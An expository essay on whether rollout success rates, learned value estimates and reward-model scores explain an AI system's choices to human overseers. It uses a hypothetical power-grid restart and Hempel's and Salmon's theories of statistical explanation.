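# Value estimates and sampled outcomes as explanations of AI choices

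## Value estimates, sampled outcomes and what an overseer asks

Many AI systems that choose between actions can assign a number to each option. A Go program can calculate the share of simulated games won after a given move. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, can predict how much reward will follow from its current situation. A chatbot's developers can score its candidate answers with a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. In each case, someone may display the number next to the choice and treat it as the reason for the choice.

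Whether the number should be treated that way matters most to overseers, the people, teams or trusted systems that must approve, correct or stop an AI system's choices. The number might explain the choice to an overseer, or it might only give evidence that the choice is good. Philosophers of science have debated a closely related question since at least the 1960s, namely whether a probability can explain why something happened.

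After a blackout, power grid operators have to bring generators, lines and customers back in some order. A bad order can overload a line or push the voltage out of range and cause another blackout. Suppose an AI system recommends plan A over plan B for restarting one part of the grid. In 1,000 simulated restarts of each plan, plan A succeeds 900 times and plan B 800 times. The operators must decide whether to go ahead.

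The figures are made up, but the setting is realistic. Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, trained AI agents to open and close switches after simulated outages on two standard test grids. On the smaller grid, which has 26 controllable switches, the agents restored about 2,294 of the 2,400 kilowatts that the local generators could supply. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), operators in a real control room already use a tool called GridOptions. It offers them several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the decision to them. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI for grid work because grids are critical infrastructure, according to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*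 (2026).

### Success rates from rollouts

A rollout is one simulation from a given situation to an end result. For plan A, the simulator loads the state of the grid after the blackout and carries out the plan step by step until that part of the grid is either running or has failed. Then it resets and repeats this with new random conditions. The success rate, usually called the win rate in games, is the share of rollouts that end in success. Here it is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B.

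A full plan fixes every step in advance. Often, though, a system is weighing only its next action, and something has to choose all the later ones. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, calls that something the rollout policy. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) gives a careful version of the procedure for game environments. Before trying each candidate action, the researchers restore exactly the same state. They play the candidate, let one frozen policy make every later decision, and stop at a fixed number of decisions or when the game ends, whichever comes first. With K continuations, the estimate for action a is the average

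$$\hat{Q}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k$$

where G_k is the score gained in continuation k. Set G to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and this average is the success rate.

An action's success rate depends heavily on the frozen policy that takes the later steps. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied ten language-model agents that repair faults in a small emulated computer network. The weakest agent went on to repair the network from 4.1% of states, and the strongest from 52.4%. Plan A's 0.90 is therefore its success rate in this simulator, with the later steps executed as the simulator assumes.

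How far could luck account for the gap between the plans? The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically wobble if someone repeated the whole exercise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a quantity that is always 0 or 1, with success rate p and n independent trials:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for plan A is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.0095. For plan B it is about 0.0126. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.0158. The gap of 0.10 is therefore a little over six standard errors. If the two plans were equally good, a gap that large would turn up less than once in a billion attempts.

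How much this comparison means depends mostly on sample size. With ten rollouts per plan, and nine successes against eight, the gap would still be 0.10, but the standard error would be 0.158, so the comparison would mean almost nothing. Precision also takes a lot of computation. Labarta and colleagues used four continuations per state, which allows a standard error as high as 0.25. Halving that error would have taken four times as many continuations. Even with four, they estimated that valuing every action in their data would take 6,000 hours of GPU time.

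The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which can be false without anyone noticing. Suppose the 1,000 restarts came from only 20 patterns of storm damage, with 50 runs of each. Runs that share a pattern tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent runs would. Miller found a reading test for language models on which ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error three times too small. If the same were true in the grid example, the gap would be about two standard errors instead of six. Dependence can also help when both plans face the same outages, because an analyst can compare the plans outage by outage and remove most of the noise that comes from some outages being hard for any plan. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this to a coding test of 164 problems. Pairing the results and averaging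 over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

Suppose that the grid rollouts are independent, each with its own draw of conditions. Plan A's advantage over plan B across all the runs in this simulator is then not due to chance, and another thousand restarts would add little. The totals may still hide a condition that changes the comparison.

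### Value estimates

Simulating a thousand futures before every decision is often too slow, so many systems learn to predict the average result directly. A value estimate is a system's prediction of how well things will go on average from a given situation or after a given action. "How well" means the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the true value of a situation s under a policy π as

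$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

R is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen if the system keeps following π.

The system has to learn this average from experience, usually by regression. Dolatyabi and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call the critic, to estimate one number from the state of the whole grid. After each batch of simulated restorations, they compared that number with the return that followed and adjusted the network to shrink the squared difference. The single guess that minimises squared error is the mean. If 900 restarts out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the best guess is 0.90, even though no restart scores 0.90. The critic's target was partly its own output, however.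 Where a recorded run stopped, the researchers added the critic's prediction of the return that would have come later, which is called bootstrapping.

The value is an average of reward, and the system's designers choose how to calculate the reward. In the restoration study, the reward rose with each kilowatt restored, weighted from 1 to 10 by the customer's importance, and fell with power losses and with any breach of voltage, current or generation limits. A value of 40 on that scale can come from a modest restoration that broke no limits or from a larger one that broke some, and it is not a probability. The value estimate for plan A should be close to the success rate of 0.90 only if the reward is 1 for a successful restart and 0 for everything else, with no discounting.

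Rollouts and learned estimates also differ in how people can check them. A rollout leaves a record of a simulated restart that someone can replay. A learned estimate is one output of a fitted function, and for a single situation there may be nothing to compare it with. Labarta and colleagues had an unusual chance to check such estimates, because their network was simple enough for them to count how many repairs remained at every turn. They trained a classifier to predict whether an agent would eventually fix the network. Given one case that ended in repair and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. They then scored each command by how much it changed the classifier's prediction. Among the 3,796 commands that moved the network closer to repair or further from it, the score had the correct sign for only 58.6%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So although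 the classifier predicted outcomes well, it was a poor guide to which commands had helped.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Some tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, do not end in a clear success or failure that can be counted. For these tasks, developers collect judgments, usually by showing a person or another AI system two outputs and asking which is better. A reward model is trained on such judgments to give each output a score, and the scores predict which output would be preferred.

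The link between scores and judgments is normally the Bradley-Terry formula. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, if output i has score r_i and output j has score r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In training, developers show the model pairs with known verdicts and penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the winner. The penalty is 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 if the loser does, so training pushes the scores of winners and losers apart.

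The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 103, or of −1 and −3. A score on its own therefore doesn't show how good an output is, and two outputs whose scores differ by 2 could both be excellent or both be terrible.

The formula also makes assumptions about how judges behave, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only score differences matter, and judgments are independent across pairs and unaffected by the quirks of particular judges. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The judgments are not facts like the answer to a sum, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable judges may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

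Suppose the grid's developers asked experienced operators to compare restart plans on paper, trained a reward model on their verdicts, and got a score of 5 for plan A and 3 for plan B. The model predicts that operators would prefer A in about 88% of comparisons. This is close to the success rate of 0.90 only by coincidence, because the 88% predicts operators' judgments, while the success rate measures outcomes in the simulated grid. Experienced operators may well prefer the plan that works, but showing that would take separate evidence.

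### Three questions about one recommendation

An operator looking at 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B might ask any of these:

1. Why did the system choose A?
2. Why does A tend to succeed?
3. Should we approve A?

In conversation, people switch between these three questions without noticing. Why the system chose A is a question about the AI system, including its software, its training and what it computed when it made the choice. Why A tends to succeed is a question about the grid, and the answer would be the same if a human engineer had drawn up the plan. Whether to approve A is a decision that depends partly on matters outside the other two questions, such as how much damage a failed restart would do, how long the hospital's own generators will last, and whether there is a plan C.

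Suppose the operators read the logs and find that a software fault makes the system recommend whichever plan is first in its list, which was A. The fault explains why the system chose A but not why A tends to succeed. It doesn't change the 900 successes, so the case for approving A is about as strong as before, although nobody should rely on the system's next recommendation. Or suppose an engineer traces A's good record to the order in which it reconnects heavy loads. That explanation could be correct even if load order played no part in the system's choice.

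The success rates bear directly on approval, since operators who want the lights back on have a plain reason to prefer the plan that restores power more often. It is much less clear what the rates contribute to the other two questions. A real case shows that rollouts can give a reasonable estimate of how a command affects an agent's prospects and still miss the damage someone was asking about. Labarta and colleagues took 102 commands that had changed the state of repair of their network and restarted a middling agent several times from just before and just after each one. Nineteen of these commands had broken something, but the rollouts gave all nineteen a score of zero, meaning no change in the agent's chances. This was probably because the agent was usually going to fail anyway, as none of its continuations from 85 of the 102 starting points ended in repair.

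Researchers who try to explain such systems make similar distinctions. Beechey and Şimşek separate an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the prediction of those outcomes, and compute a different explanation for each. With the third kind, an overseer can also ask why the estimate for plan A was 0.90 and not 0.70. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. An operator who asks why the system chose A is asking about a single action, so a summary of the system's general behaviour may not help much.

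Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an "explanation", which describes how a decision came about, from a "justification", which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the people it affects. In ordinary English, asking someone to explain a decision is often a polite way of asking them to defend it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1978), whose work on statistical explanation is highly relevant to the grid example, warned that failing to distinguish requests for scientific explanation from other kinds of question leads to "endless philosophical confusion". Overseers may well want both an explanation and a justification. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), power-system operators need to understand the assumptions and computational path behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

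### Evidence that something is so, and an account of why

Bas van Fraassen (1980), another philosopher of science, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On that definition, "should we approve A?" does not ask for an explanation, though explanations may help to settle it. The other two questions do, and each has its own explanandum, or fact to be explained. The first is that the system recommended A rather than B, and the second is that A succeeds in about nine restarts out of ten. If the operators go ahead and the restart works, that single success will be a third explanandum, and what explains the general tendency may or may not explain it.

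It is worth stating exactly what is to be explained, because small changes in the question call for different answers. Answering "Why A rather than B?" requires comparing the two plans. "Why A rather than waiting until morning?" is about the drawbacks of delay, so plan B's 1,000 restarts are irrelevant to it.

Evidence that something is so is also different from an explanation of why it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that most theories of explanation allow a set of claims to be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. The best-known example is a flagpole. Given the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, the laws of optics yield the length of the shadow, and this seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The same laws also yield the pole's height from its shadow. With the sun at 45 degrees,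 a ten-metre shadow shows that the pole is ten metres tall, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall, which one would have to learn from whoever put it up.

The tally of 900 in 1,000 is evidence that plan A tends to succeed in the simulator. Whether it also helps explain the system's choice depends on how the system made that choice. Two control rooms could show the same figures on the screen. In one, the system ran the simulations first, compared 0.90 with 0.80 and took the larger, so the figures contributed to the choice. In the other, a trained network had already chosen A, and a separate program ran the restarts afterwards to fill in the report. Operators in both rooms have the same evidence for approving the plan, but they cannot tell from the figures alone which room they are in. They would need a record of how the system reached its recommendation.

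## The view that a high success rate explains an outcome

Suppose the operators approve plan A and the power comes back. When a colleague asks why the restart worked, an operator answers that plan A works nine times out of ten. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the most influential defence of answers like this in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He held that explaining an event means showing that it "was to be expected", given the circumstances and the relevant laws.

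Hempel, too, distinguished explaining an event from giving evidence for it, but he thought that anyone who can properly explain an event has information that would have been a good reason to expect it. On this account, the figure that led the operators to expect success might help explain the success afterward.

His simplest model is deductive-nomological explanation, where "nomological" means involving laws. One of his examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he saw soap bubbles swell out from under upturned glasses and then shrink back. The glasses had come out of hot suds and trapped cool air. The air warmed and expanded, pushing the soap film outwards, and then the glasses cooled and the bubbles receded. These facts, together with the laws governing gases and heat, logically entail that the bubbles grow and then shrink.

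The laws are essential, and not every true generalisation is a law. If all the members of a school board happen to be bald, that doesn't explain why any one of them is bald, and it gives no reason to think that a new member would be bald too.

### Explanation by high probability

People often lack laws strict enough for a deduction. In Hempel's main example, a patient called John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so Jones's recovery doesn't follow logically from his treatment. If penicillin cures nearly all of them, though, his recovery was very likely. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation: a statistical law and the facts of the case make the explanandum highly probable. Its general form is

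$$\begin{array}{l} p(G \mid F) = r \\ F(i) \\ \hline\hline G(i) \end{array}\quad [r]$$

The top line is the statistical law, which gives the probability r that a case of kind F has outcome G. The next line is the particular fact that i is a case of kind F. The fact to be explained, that i had outcome G, is below the double line. The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without proving it, and the r in brackets is the strength of that support. In Jones's case, F is a streptococcal infection treated with penicillin, G is recovery, and r is close to 1.

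Hempel argued that we can't simply conclude that Jones "almost certainly" recovers, because "almost certainly" describes the relation between a conclusion and some particular evidence. The same recovery can be almost certain given one set of facts and very unlikely given another.

The argument explains an outcome only if r is fairly close to 1. Hempel refused to name a minimum because any particular number, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. He accepted that the law "a fair coin lands heads half the time" cannot explain why one toss came up heads. The same law can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since a result in that range has a probability above 0.95.

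Some philosophers objected that a statistical argument cannot explain an event, because its premises could be true even if the event did not happen. Hempel thought this standard would rule out too much good science. For example, physicists explain why 10 milligrams of radon shrank to about 2.5 milligrams in 7.64 days by citing its half-life of 3.82 days. Each atom decays by chance, but the sample contains so many atoms that a very different result is extremely unlikely.

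### Conflicting statistics

Suppose Jones's streptococcal infection is of a strain that resists penicillin, and that nearly all patients with that strain fail to recover after taking it. Two arguments of the same form, both with true premises, now support opposite conclusions. One makes Jones's recovery nearly certain because he took penicillin for a streptococcal infection, and the other makes his failure to recover nearly certain because the strain is resistant. Whatever happens to Jones, someone can argue that it was to be expected. Deductive explanations don't have this problem, since true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

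Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity, which takes into account everything that people in the situation accept as known. If this knowledge puts Jones in a narrower class than the one in the argument, it must also imply that the probability of recovery in the narrower class is the same. Otherwise the argument doesn't explain his recovery. The one exception is probabilities that are true by mathematics alone, such as the probability of 1 that a patient recovers, given that he is among those who recover.

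So doctors who know that a patient has the resistant strain cannot use the general cure rate, but physicists who know the temperature of a radon sample can still use the half-life, because temperature doesn't affect the decay.

The requirement makes statistical explanation relative to what people know. Doctors who don't know that Jones's strain is resistant can explain his recovery by the general cure rate, but they lose that explanation once a laboratory report shows the resistance. Hempel (1968) emphasised in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* that the number r also differs from the doctors' confidence that Jones recovered. Doctors who have watched him walk out of the hospital can be certain that he recovered, even if the explanation's premises give recovery a probability of only 0.95.

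### The schema applied to the grid

Here is the operator's answer, written out in Hempel's form:

1. Restarts of this kind under plan A succeed with probability 0.90.
2. Last night's restart was of this kind, and the operators used plan A.
3. So last night's restart succeeded. [0.90]

A probability of 0.90 is probably high enough, since Hempel used 0.9 in his own example about malaria. The phrase "of this kind" is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 simulated restarts were in extreme cold, and plan A succeeded in only 40 of those 100. If the operators know this, and know that last night was extremely cold, the requirement of maximal specificity rules out the argument, because the relevant probability is 0.40. If nobody has sorted the runs by temperature, the argument still counts as an explanation relative to what the operators know.

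Even if every line of the argument is correct, its conclusion is that the restart succeeded. Nothing in the argument makes it likely that the system would recommend plan A. To do that, the premises would have to include something about the system, such as its selection rule, the procedure that turns values or scores into a choice. If the system always recommends the plan with the highest simulated success rate, and A's rate was the higher of the two, it follows that the system recommended A. This deductive explanation of the choice uses the fact that 0.90 is more than 0.80, and it would work just as well with rates of 0.20 and 0.10.

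The argument doesn't explain why plan A tends to succeed either, because that tendency is its first premise. Hempel had a separate model for such cases, deductive-statistical explanation, which derives one statistical law from others. Suppose plan A succeeds exactly when two switches both work, and each switch independently works 95% of the time. The probability that both work is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which explains plan A's success rate.

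### Whether a simulated frequency can be a law

The first line of the argument has to be a law, but the operators have only a tally of 900 successes in 1,000 runs. Hempel argues that a long list of past coin tosses may be a good basis for predicting the next hundred, but it doesn't explain how they turn out. A statistical law, by contrast, covers possible cases as well as actual ones. His example is a regular four-sided die, which has a probability of 1/4 of landing on a given face even if someone destroys it before anyone throws it. Throws of similar dice could provide evidence for that probability.

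So a plan can have a real probability of success even though the operators will restart this part of the grid under these conditions only once. Hempel added that a statistical law must concern a kind of event that could in principle happen indefinitely often. "A run of plan A in this simulator, with conditions drawn at random" describes such a kind, but "the 1,000 runs in last night's log" does not, because it limits the number of cases. The tally is therefore evidence for a law about the simulator, and it estimates the probability of success fairly precisely, with a standard error of about 0.01.

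But the colleague asked about the real grid, and another of Hempel's examples shows the danger of generalizing from simulated restarts to real ones. He defined a "fleagaroo jump" as a jump that is either made by a flea and examined before 2000, or made by a kangaroo and not examined before 2000. A researcher in the 1960s might find that 90% of the fleagaroo jumps examined cover less than a foot. All of those jumps would be made by fleas, so they would be no guide to how far kangaroos jump. Calling both simulated and real restarts "restarts under plan A" could hide a similar difference. Engineers may have good grounds for trusting the simulator, such as its having reproduced what happened in earlier blackouts. Those grounds have to support the first premise, and running the simulator another million times would not strengthen them.

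A learned value estimate fits the schema less well than a success rate does. Hempel counted statements about averages as statistical laws, but an average return doesn't by itself make any particular result likely. An estimate might also predict success well without helping to explain it. For example, doctors can predict measles from small whitish spots inside the cheeks, but it would be odd to say that a patient developed a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggested that people hesitate to say this because they doubt that measles always follows the spots, since a small local dose of the virus might cause spots alone. He left open whether every good basis for a prediction could also explain what it predicts.

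### Neural networks and the mammogram system

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies Hempel's models to neural networks, along with two models based on causes and mechanisms. Its main example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to classify the density of breast tissue in mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. From a set of 58,894 mammograms of 39,272 women, the researchers used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. The network agreed with expert assessments of the test images 77% of the time when sorting them into four density categories, and 87% of the time when classifying tissue only as dense or not dense. In later clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

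Erasmus and colleagues explain a single classification by deducing it from the numbers that represent the image, the network's structure and all its weights, and the rule that an image goes into the class to which the network assigns the highest probability. This explanation answers the same kind of question as "why did the system choose A?", and its premises don't include the agreement rate.

They use the inductive-statistical model to explain the network's accuracy. The training procedure supplies the statistical laws and the training images supply the facts, which together are supposed to make accurate classifications probable. So the 87% is part of what they want to explain, whereas the operator used the 90% to explain something else.

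Their account of accuracy is only a sketch, as they acknowledge. It lacks a law that leads from this training procedure to a high rate of agreement on new images. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, reported that researchers had several promising ideas about why deep networks do well on new data but no satisfactory answer. Without such a law, citing the training data shows a hospital where the accuracy came from, but not that it was to be expected.

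Erasmus and colleagues also argue, against a common view, that a network does not become harder to explain as it becomes more complex. If a conclusion follows from two premises, it still follows when someone replaces one of them with a thousand detailed premises that together entail the original. The longer deduction may be far harder to understand, but in their view it is still an explanation.

Some philosophers object that an explanation must suit its audience and produce understanding. If a radiologist gets a complete list of a model's weights and understands nothing, it seems strange to call the list an explanation.

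Erasmus and colleagues reply that to understand something, a person needs an explanation of it and also something more, such as background knowledge or the ability to grasp the explanation. The network's engineer may understand a deduction that confuses the radiologist, but it would be odd to say that it is an explanation only when the engineer reads it. When people can't understand an explanation, Erasmus and colleagues recommend what they call interpretation, which means producing another explanation that those people can understand better. For the radiologist, the new explanation might show roughly which pixels led the network to call the tissue dense.

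Räz is unconvinced, and argues that the whole history behind an output, including the model, its training and all its data, is not an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp. He also points out that some arguments with Hempel's deductive form are poor explanations, so having that form proves little.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that a radiologist with a list of weights lacks something she needs, and an overseer deciding whether to stop a system needs it too. The grid's success rates have the opposite problem. Anyone can understand 0.90, but it doesn't explain the system's choice, and making it easier to understand wouldn't change that.

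### Premises that make no difference

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gave a famous example of a poor explanation with the right form. A man, also called John Jones, regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones avoids pregnancy. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are not why Jones avoids pregnancy.

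Salmon also gave statistical examples. Almost all colds clear up within a week, whether or not the person takes vitamin C. A man who took it was therefore almost certain to recover within a week, but the vitamin C doesn't explain his recovery. Requiring maximal specificity doesn't remove the problem, because it prevents people from ignoring known facts that would change the probability, but not from adding facts that leave it unchanged.

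The operator's answer has the same weakness. Suppose nine restarts in ten would succeed under any sensible plan. The argument about plan A would still have true premises and give success a probability of 0.90, even though choosing plan A made no difference. In the original example, plan B's rate of 0.80 is a sign that the choice mattered, at least in the simulator. But the argument doesn't mention plan B, and Hempel's conditions don't require it to, so a colleague who hears only that plan A works nine times out of ten can't tell whether choosing it helped.

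Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which someone explains why salt dissolved in water by saying that a witch had put a spell on it. They say that irrelevant premises make an explanation much worse, though it remains an explanation, and that an accurate network's complexity isn't irrelevant in this way. They may be right about the network's weights, but their point doesn't apply to a success rate that would have been the same whatever the system recommended. Salmon concluded that explanations should cite the factors that change a probability, and other philosophers concluded that they should cite causes.

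### A winning move with a 30% win rate

A game program is in a bad position where its best move wins 30% of rollouts and every other move wins 10% or less. It plays the best move and wins. Hempel's account leaves the win unexplained, because 0.30 is far below 1. The same statistics would have come closer to explaining a loss, which had a probability of 0.70.

Hempel's defenders could accept this and say that perhaps the program was lucky, and nothing in the statistics explains why it won this game. If the true win rate is 0.30, the statistics can still explain why the program would win between 2,900 and 3,100 of 10,000 independent games from that position, since the probability of that is about 0.97. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more radical version of this idea, in which statistical theories explain the probabilities of individual outcomes but never the outcomes themselves.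 That view would be consistent, but the operator's explanation of last night's restart would no longer count as an explanation.

The alternative is to drop the requirement of high probability. Salmon (1977) pointed out that Hempel's writings allow two readings of an inductive-statistical argument. On the first, it is an argument in the ordinary sense, which entitles people to accept its conclusion, and a probability of 0.30 is clearly too low. On the second, it only states how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so 0.30 is as legitimate as 0.90 and the requirement is unnecessary. Erasmus and colleagues similarly allow that an explanation may give the outcome it explains a low probability, though they consider such an explanation less good. The original point of explaining the win was to show that it was to be expected, and neither kind of explanation does that.

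The program's choice of move is much easier to explain. If its selection rule is to play the move with the highest win rate, it had to play the 30% move, however likely it was to lose. An overseer should also have approved the move, because every alternative was worse. Both the choice and the approval depend on how 30% compares with the other moves' win rates, whereas Hempel's requirement concerns only how close a win rate is to 1.

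## The view that a probability explains only with the factors that change it

The man who took vitamin C would have been just as likely to recover without it. To rule out explanations that cite such irrelevant factors, Salmon required an explanation to cite factors that change the probability of the outcome. He argued that an explanation that meets this requirement can give the outcome a high or low probability.

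To say what makes a difference, one first has to say to what. A reference class is the group of cases from which someone takes a probability, such as all restarts under plan A. Let R be a reference class, S an outcome and F some factor that divides the class. F is statistically relevant to S within R if

$$P(S \mid R, F) \neq P(S \mid R)$$

Salmon's example is a man's chance of being alive in ten years. His age of 42, his job repairing steeples and his advanced lung cancer matter because each changes that probability. His eye colour and the even number on his licence plate don't change it.

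### Homogeneous partitions

A reference class is homogeneous for an outcome if no relevant factor could split it further. Salmon counts only factors that someone could identify without already knowing the outcome. Otherwise, "the restarts that succeeded" would split any class of restarts perfectly and explain nothing. If the outcome is drawing a red ball from an urn, "drawn with the left hand" is an acceptable factor, but "a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" is not, because it only means "red".

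A homogeneous partition divides a class into homogeneous groups, or cells. Salmon adds that no two cells may have the same probability. This condition excludes vitamin C from the explanation of why a cold cleared up. If colds are divided by whether the patient took it, the two cells have the same recovery rate and must be merged.

A full explanation then has three ingredients. One is the prior probability, which is the probability of the outcome in the original class, before anyone cites a factor. The others are the probability in each cell and the cell that contains the present case. In Salmon's formal statement the prior comes in with the question, since asking "why did this restart succeed?" already places the event among restarts. It is also the average of the cell probabilities, weighted by how many cases fall in each:

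$$P(S \mid R) = \sum_i P(C_i \mid R)\, p_i$$

where C_i is a cell and p_i is the probability of the outcome in it.

Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is that the event happened. Salmon thought of it as a collection of everything that affects the event's probability, even if that collection wouldn't persuade anyone that the event would happen.

### A damaged transformer

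Suppose that one transformer in the simulated grid is damaged in 100 of the 1,000 runs of each plan. Plan A sends most of the power through it, while plan B goes around it by a less reliable route. An engineer sorts the runs:

| Transformer | Successes under plan A | Successes under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 900 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Damaged | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All runs | 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

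If we take these frequencies as the probabilities, damage is relevant under plan A, because the success rate is 1 without damage, 0 with it and 0.90 overall. Damage is irrelevant under plan B, because the success rate is 0.80 in every row.

The totals are the same as before, but they favor the wrong plan whenever the transformer is damaged. An operator who knows about the damage and still chooses by comparing 0.90 with 0.80 will pick a plan that failed in all 100 such runs over one that worked in 80 of them. Operators who don't know the transformer's condition would benefit from inspecting it. Using A when the transformer is sound and B when it is damaged would succeed in 980 of 1,000 runs, so an inspection would cut the failures from 100 to 20.

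Now suppose the transformer was sound last night, the operators used plan A, and the power came back. To explain why the restart succeeded, we can take restarts under either plan as the class. The prior probability of success is then 0.85, and the partition has three cells. Restarts under A with a sound transformer always succeed, and restarts under A with a damaged transformer never do. Restarts under B form a single cell because they succeed 80% of the time whether or not the transformer is damaged. Last night's restart was in the first cell.

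That is a much better answer than "plan A works nine times out of ten". The colleague who hears it learns that the choice of plan mattered, what it depended on, and what would have happened otherwise, at least in the simulator. The 0.90 alone leaves out the partition and the cell. It is an average of the cells' success probabilities, 1 and 0, weighted nine to one, and no cell has a success probability of 0.90.

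Salmon also proposed a number for how much a class hides. Give every case the probability of its cell, take the variance of those probabilities, and multiply by 4. The result is 0 for a homogeneous class. It is 1 for a coin-tossing game in which half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. For plan A it is

$$4\left[0.9\,(1-0.9)^2 + 0.1\,(0-0.9)^2\right] = 0.36$$

which is as high as it can go for any class with an overall success rate of 0.90. The transformer accounts for all the variation in plan A's results. For plan B the figure is 0, so as far as this factor goes, the 0.80 hides nothing. A control room could easily show this number beside the success rate, though it would reflect only the factors that somebody had thought to check.

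All of this explains why restarts succeed, but the system's recommendation has its own relevant factors. If the system never receives a reading from the transformer, damage is irrelevant to what it recommends, however much it affects the outcome. The operators could test this by running the system on the same blackout with and without the damage and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the system recommends plan A both times, its recommendation does not depend on the damage, the one fact that should reverse it.

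### The same facts behind a success and a failure

Without the high-probability requirement, a factor can explain an outcome even if it lowers the outcome's probability or leaves it unchanged. Salmon openly accepted this odd consequence. He imagined a game played with two biased pennies, used equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the prior probability of heads is 0.5. Suppose a toss lands heads and the player used the penny biased towards tails. Citing that penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon held that it still explains the result. He then added a fair penny to the game. Identifying this penny as the one tossed leaves the probability of heads at 0.5, and he counted this as an explanation as well, because it divides the class of all tosses correctly and assigns the toss to its cell.

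His reason was that improbable things do happen, and he thought it a "peculiar prejudice" to say that only probable ones can have explanations. Suppose a single atom decays during a given minute in an alloy of uranium-238 and stable lead. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so any given atom of it was extremely unlikely to decay in that minute. Still, the fact that the atom was uranium seems informative, since a lead atom wouldn't have decayed at all. According to the physics Salmon relied on, no further factor exists that would explain the decay.

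The case in which the game program won with a 30% move fits this account. Every alternative won less often, so the choice of move was relevant to the win, and 0.30 is the probability of winning in that move's cell.

Oddly, the explanation of a plan B restart is the same whether it succeeds or fails. In both cases, the explanation is that it was a plan B restart and that these succeed 80% of the time and fail 20% of the time. An operator could write the report before the restart and fill in the result afterwards.

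Some philosophers disagreed. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of Salmon's and Richard Jeffrey's criticisms of Hempel, but insisted that an explanation must make probable what it explains. Salmon later described this view in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* as holding that to explain an event is to show that it had to happen. A high probability does this in part, and the higher it is, the better the explanation. Salmon replied that there are infinitely many ways to measure this partial necessity and no good grounds for choosing one. He was more sympathetic to Peter Railton, who pointed out that Hempel had required an event both to fall under a law and to be expected. Railton thought the law was what mattered, and a rare radioactive decay falls under a law without being expected.

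Railton's distinction helps more with uranium decay than with power grid restarts. Physicists have strong theoretical grounds for saying that nothing further determines which atom decays, but nobody has such grounds for saying the same about a failed restart. If an engineer later finds that the same circuit breaker stuck in all 200 of plan B's failures, then plan B's runs were never homogeneous, and "these fail 20% of the time" was an incomplete explanation. When an explanation fits a success and a failure equally well, an overseer usually has reason to look for further causes.

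### Which class a restart belongs to

Last night's restart belongs to many classes, such as restarts, restarts under plan A, and restarts under plan A in winter. These classes may have different success rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach, whose theory of probability Salmon was developing, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon noticed that these two requirements conflict, because narrower classes contain fewer cases and so have less reliable statistics. He instead recommended the broadest homogeneous class, which is formed by dividing cases by every relevant factor and no others.

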